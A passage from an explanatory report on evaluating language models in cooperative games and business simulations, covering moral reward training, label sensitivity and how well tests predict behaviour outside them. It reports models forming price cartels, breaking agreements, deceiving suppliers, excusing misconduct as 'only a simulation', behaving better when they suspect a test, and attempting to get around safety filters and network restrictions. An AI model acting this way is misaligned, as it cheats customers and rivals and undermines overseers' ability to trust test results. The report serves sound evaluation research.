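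The negotiation game is more worrying because its payoffs and its training reward favour different behaviour. The two players value the resources differently, so both can gain from a trade, but a zero-sum reward gives the pair nothing for trading well. Suppose a trade would be worth 8 to one player and 6 to the other. If the win goes to whoever gains more, the second player should refuse, even though the trade would benefit both. A model trained this way could learn to reject fair deals. A simple check would be to let the trained and untrained versions trade with partners for their own gain and compare how many beneficial deals each turns down.

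In games such as noughts and crosses, a program applies the rules exactly, so a player can win only by playing well, whereas a message in El and Zou's experiment could win by being false. If zero-sum training on games with exact rules made models treat people worse, that would be evidence that competition itself does harm, but neither study provides such evidence.

### Training on cooperative rewards

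If rewards can make models less honest, they might also make them more cooperative. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They changed the reward but kept the game the same, so their study tests the effect of the objective more directly than a comparison between two commercial models would.

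The selfish reward was the agent's own payoff, and the utilitarian reward was both players' total payoff. The deontological reward, named after the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, penalised the agent for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

The two moral rewards differ when the partner defects. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent facing a defector gets a utilitarian reward of 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. The utilitarian reward therefore favours cooperating, even though the agent then earns 0 and the defector earns 5. The deontological reward penalises only defecting against a partner that has cooperated, so it is the same for both choices here and the agent can defect to protect itself.

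Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had already developed. Some of the moral strategies carried over from the prisoner's dilemma to several other games with payoff tables, so the models had learned something more general than how to play one game. But in the new games the models still chose between labelled options, which is much simpler than bargaining by email or deciding whether to pay a refund.

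Developers can also train a model on examples of good choices instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on the choices two kinds of player would make in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. The researchers calculate these choices using formulas from economics. One kind of player, *homo economicus*, cares only about its own payoff. The other, *homo moralis*, also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

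In its standard form, the formula for *homo moralis* is (1 − κ) times the player's actual payoff plus κ times the payoff it would get if both players made the same choice. The weight κ is between 0 and 1. If both players move at once, with the usual payoffs, the player's value for each choice is:

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperates if κ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | 3 | 5 − 4κ | 1/2 |
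| Partner defects | 3κ | 1 | 1/3 |

A small amount of this kind of morality can therefore leave a player exploiting cooperators while giving way to defectors. With κ at 0.4, the player defects against a cooperator, because defecting scores 3.4 and cooperating scores 3, but cooperates with a defector, because cooperating scores 1.2 and defecting scores 1. A developer who generated training examples with this weight would be teaching the model to exploit cooperative partners, even though the formula contains a moral term. The developer could find the problem by calculating the player's choices before training.

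Moral training can also carry over to written dilemmas outside the training set. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning shifted a model's choices in such dilemmas towards utilitarian or deontological reasoning. The model trained on deontological choices still agreed somewhat with utilitarian ones, scoring 0.265. Training for virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, worked less well. Because the model had nothing to gain in these dilemmas, the results don't show whether it would keep to a principle when breaking it would earn more points.

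Training models to cooperate also carries risks. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that ethical constraints can encourage models to cooperate but may also make them easier for self-interested agents to exploit. An agent that always cooperates has no defence against one that always defects, but tit-for-tat loses to a constant defector only narrowly and still cooperates fully with agents that cooperate in return.

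Opus 4.8's losses to scammers look similar, but they do not show that an honest model has to be gullible. Opus 4.7's training had combined business skills with defence against adversarial agents, and Anthropic removed both for Opus 4.8. Checking a supplier's price or refusing to pay a suspicious invoice requires no dishonesty. Developers could reward these defences while penalising false claims, then test the model with partners who are fair, fraudulent or easy to exploit. If the model resists fraud but cheats the easy targets, it has learned to win at their expense. If it pays everyone, it has learned to cooperate without defending itself.

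## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour outside it

A model that handles honest, fraudulent and gullible partners well in a test might still treat them differently in a real sale. A test often names the choices in a way that real life doesn't, and it may give the model clues that nobody will be hurt. An evaluator therefore has to change these details and check whether the result stays the same.

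### New labels for the same choices

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which four open models from 2024 played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with the usual payoffs. The prompt named the game, called the options Cooperate and Defect, and asked only for a choice. Each of the three larger models cooperated in every round of its ten runs. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, defected in almost every round of its 15 runs.

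Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt in steps, with three to five runs per model at each step. The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated:

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No statement that mutual defection is the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral description that doesn't name the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
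| Neutral description, every payoff doubled and raised by 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Neutral description, options called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models kept cooperating through every change to the prompt until the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" were removed. The smallest model defected when the prompt named the game, but its behaviour changed earlier, once the name was removed. If it had defected because it worked out that defecting scores higher, removing the name should have made no difference. It probably recognised a well-known game and repeated the standard answer.

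The figures in the last row are rough because the standard deviations between runs range from 13 to 32 percentage points. In another run, where the models always gave their most probable answer, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated throughout, even with the shapes. A model that tends to choose circles, or whichever option comes first, could also appear to cooperate. A broader test used 48 games with random payoffs and assigned the shapes at random. In the six games that were social dilemmas, the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

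Other changes affected cooperation as much as the labels did. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let Llama-3-70B reason step by step before choosing, it went from always cooperating to almost always defecting, even though the prompt still used the original words. The larger models also stopped cooperating when they played against Llama-3-8B, so the word "Cooperate" did not make them cooperate unconditionally.

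Looking inside the network doesn't yet avoid the problem. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured which option Llama-3-8B favoured after each layer. The model favoured defecting for about three-quarters of the layers, then swung to 95% for cooperating near the end and finished at 39% for cooperating. With the shapes, the late swing disappeared. They also claim that the final reading ranks three of the models by how they behave when they reason step by step. Their results contradict this, because Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative reading, 82%, but defected almost every time.

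Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most of its choices when Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters, so cooperation by language models doesn't always depend on the label. But a high cooperation rate from a single wording is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a real negotiation, where nobody labels the options. An evaluator can repeat the test with several sets of labels, shuffle their order, and describe the same payoffs as an ordinary business decision.

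### Matching a group without matching its members

Researchers also use language models as stand-ins for people, as El and Zou did for shoppers and voters. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares models with the participants in an earlier experiment. Each player had a place in a network and repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated got 7 points each, a player who defected against a cooperator got 10, and every other payoff was 0. Greed was therefore 3 and fear was 0. The prompts called the options GREEN and BROWN to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

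Of the nine models tested, Llama 4 came closest to the human average on a grid of 625 players, so the researchers used it for the main comparison. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. The spread in this table is the standard deviation of the players' individual cooperation rates, in percentage points:

| Network | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
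|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven, with 2 to 16 neighbours each | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled each round | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, neighbours reshuffled each round | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The averages differ by 4 to 9 points, which is a loose match, especially for a model selected because it matched. The variation between individuals differs more, since some people cooperated often and others hardly ever, while most copies of Llama 4 behaved similarly. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues reproduced the distribution of human cooperation rates better with weighted coin flips than with the model.

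The model also responded to its neighbours differently from people. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the number of neighbours who cooperated, and the relationship differed depending on whether they had just cooperated or defected. The model's responses were often steeper, and on the grid, its players that had just defected responded in the opposite direction to people. Replacing a fifth of the model's players with random ones brought some measures closer to the human data but didn't correct these responses.

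AI players can match people's average cooperation rate without responding to their neighbours as people do, because different decision rules can lead to the same average. Suppose *c* is the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round. In one group, each player cooperates with probability 0.2 + 0.5*c*, so players are more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did. In another, the probability is 0.6 − 0.5*c*, so players take advantage of cooperative neighbours. Both groups settle at 40% cooperation, because putting 0.4 into either formula gives 0.4 back.

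If an experimenter arranged for 80% of a player's neighbours to cooperate, the player would cooperate with probability 0.6 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. A researcher who had checked only the averages could not have predicted this difference. Language models that match a human average may therefore predict that average well enough under similar conditions, but not how people would respond to a new fine or a persistent exploiter.

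### When a model suspects that nobody is real

In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 often justified misconduct by pointing out that it was in a simulation. It reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In one run it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". The model refused insurance fraud but was willing to lie and collude, so Andon Labs speculates that its limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than on how much harm the act does.

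Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also restrain a model. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.8 considered both the risk of being reported for collusion and the punishments the simulation's designers might have programmed.

If a model cheats in a test because it thinks the victims are imaginary, the test exaggerates how much it would cheat real people. But if it behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, the test makes it look safer than it is. The model's stated reasons can't show which effect is larger.

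Anthropic tested this more directly in an early version of Opus 4.8 by suppressing internal signs that the model thought it was being evaluated:

1. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts. In one pair, the only difference was whether a conversation was a test or an ordinary chat.
2. They subtracted one recording from the other to get a direction associated with being tested. They obtained two more directions in a similar way, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed.
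3. They pushed the model's activity away from one of these directions while it worked through 200 audit scenarios, chosen partly because the model tended to mention tests in them.
4. For comparison, they did the same with unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

Suppressing each of the three test-related directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. Anthropic calls the increases in misbehaviour moderate and shows them in charts without giving figures. The largest increases were in deception, leaving out important information, and helping people with harmful requests. Power-seeking and self-preservation stayed rare.

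The unrelated directions also increased misconduct, though by less, and one of them reduced talk of tests about as much as the test-related directions did. Some of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the model in any direction. For example, if misconduct rose by 0.5 points with a test-related direction and 0.3 with an unrelated one, only the 0.2-point difference could plausibly come from suppressing awareness. The disturbance also made the model's output worse in general. In many of the affected scenarios, the model identified a problem while reasoning but did not account for it in its answer, which might indicate impairment rather than hidden motives.

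The experiment is modest evidence that Opus 4.8 behaves somewhat better when it suspects a test. It doesn't show what would happen in Vending-Bench, where the same suspicion can serve as an excuse for dishonesty. Suppressing the suspicion there might make a model more honest, but nobody appears to have tried this.

A more realistic test gives a model less reason to suspect it is being tested, but realism is hard to achieve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Opus 4.8 could tell real work from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic built scenarios that began with transcripts of its employees' real coding sessions and gave the model working tools. These were much harder for the model to tell from real use.

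A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Anthropic considers its method for detecting these signs preliminary.

### When two tests disagree

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In the system card, Anthropic calls it its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, ahead of Opus 4.8. That same month, Opus 5 joined cartels in all six of its games in Vending-Bench Arena. TechFeed, summarising another outlet's report, says this directly challenges Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 was less deceptive than the company's other recent models.

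Both results can be correct, because the tests put the model in different situations. In the audit, another AI model invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up most of the tool results. The audit of Opus 4.8 used about 1,300 sets of starting instructions. Many of the audit's measures concern the user, such as whether the model misleads them or helps them do harm. In the Arena, the model deceives suppliers and competitors.

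An average over many scenarios can hide consistent misconduct in a few. If 13 of 1,300 scenarios involved commercial rivals, and a model colluded in all 13 but behaved perfectly elsewhere, its overall rate of misconduct would be 1%. The rate also depends on the unit of counting. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in six games, or almost two per game. If the games were as long as solo runs of 3,000 to 6,000 messages, that is one broken agreement for every 1,600 to 3,300 messages.

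Anthropic's graders could help explain the disagreement by scoring the Arena transcripts with the audit's criteria. If Opus 5 scored poorly, the audit probably contains too few situations like those in the Arena. If the graders found its conduct acceptable, the two tests use different standards for misconduct. For example, the graders might treat a false quote to a simulated supplier as part of a game.

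Until someone makes that comparison, neither result should be treated as the model's general behaviour. OpenAI similarly warned that its own stress tests of Anthropic's Claude 4 models did not directly represent real-world misbehaviour. News coverage can blur the distinction further, as when Vending Times (2026) reported Opus 5's solo record and its 11 broken Arena agreements in one sentence.

### What 24 runs can support

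Even when a test measures the right thing, a few runs may not be enough to compare models. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit such a result. The method for calculating it should produce a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. Wilson's method for single rates and Newcombe's for differences give these ranges:

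| | Observed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 75% | 47% to 91% |
| Opus 4.8 | 33% | 14% to 61% |
| Difference | 42 percentage points | 2 to 67 percentage points |

The data suggest that Fable 5 forms cartels more often than Opus 4.8 but don't establish it, and the difference could be large or close to zero. The interval for the difference just excludes zero, but under Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small samples, chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in ten. If the true rates were 75% and 33%, an evaluator would need about 26 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

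Even when a model colludes in all of its test games or in none, a small number of games leaves its true rate of collusion uncertain. GPT-5.5 joined no cartels in five Arena games, but a model that colluded in 45% of games would still have a 5% chance of joining none in five. Opus 5 joined cartels in all six of its games, but a model that colluded in 61% of games would do that 5% of the time. Counting emails instead of games adds little evidence, because fifty messages about one price agreement are not independent of each other.

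More runs of the simulation would narrow these intervals, but only for the same rules and prompts. They can't show how often a model would collude in a real market.

### Shops and vending machines in the real world

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic describes the project as a way to see how results from the simulated business carry over to the physical world. The company concluded that the model nearly succeeded but failed in curious ways. Futurism contrasts the simulated cartel led by Opus 4.6 with a real AI-run kiosk in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, which lost its money.

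Neither shop looks much like the ruthless traders in the Arena, but the shops are a poor test of whether the Arena's results apply outside it. A lone office shop has no competing seller to fix prices with. Sonnet 3.7 is also much older than the models that formed cartels, so a difference in conduct could be due to either the model or the setting.

Andon Labs collected broader evidence from its seven physical machines in 2025. Six models ran the machines, serving more than 500 people and taking over $14,000 in sales. The company monitored the models for deception and power-seeking, and for more specific problems such as scamming customers. This is the right kind of record to compare with a simulation, but it predates the cartels of 2026, and with sales of about $2,000 per machine, the models had little to gain from misconduct.

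More recently, Anthropic monitored its own employees' use of Opus 5. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, it found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. The model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Opus 5 also broke rules in the Arena while pursuing an assigned goal. The low rate among employees is weak evidence of how the model would behave as a seller, because most work for a colleague offers no chance to cheat a competitor.

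There is some evidence that simulations of simpler pricing software match real markets. The rise in margins at German petrol stations is consistent with what Calvano and colleagues found in their simulated markets. There appears to be no comparable study of language models as sellers.

An evaluator could compare behaviour in and outside a test directly by putting the same model, with the same instructions, in charge of a real shop and a simulated one. The evaluator would record the same conduct in both, such as unpaid refunds and false quotes to suppliers. The simulation could be built from the real shop's emails and orders so that the model faced the same opportunities in each. If the model paid refunds to real customers but withheld them from simulated ones, the simulation would have overstated the problem. To test for collusion, the evaluator would need at least two real sellers and a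 way to stop them before their customers paid inflated prices.
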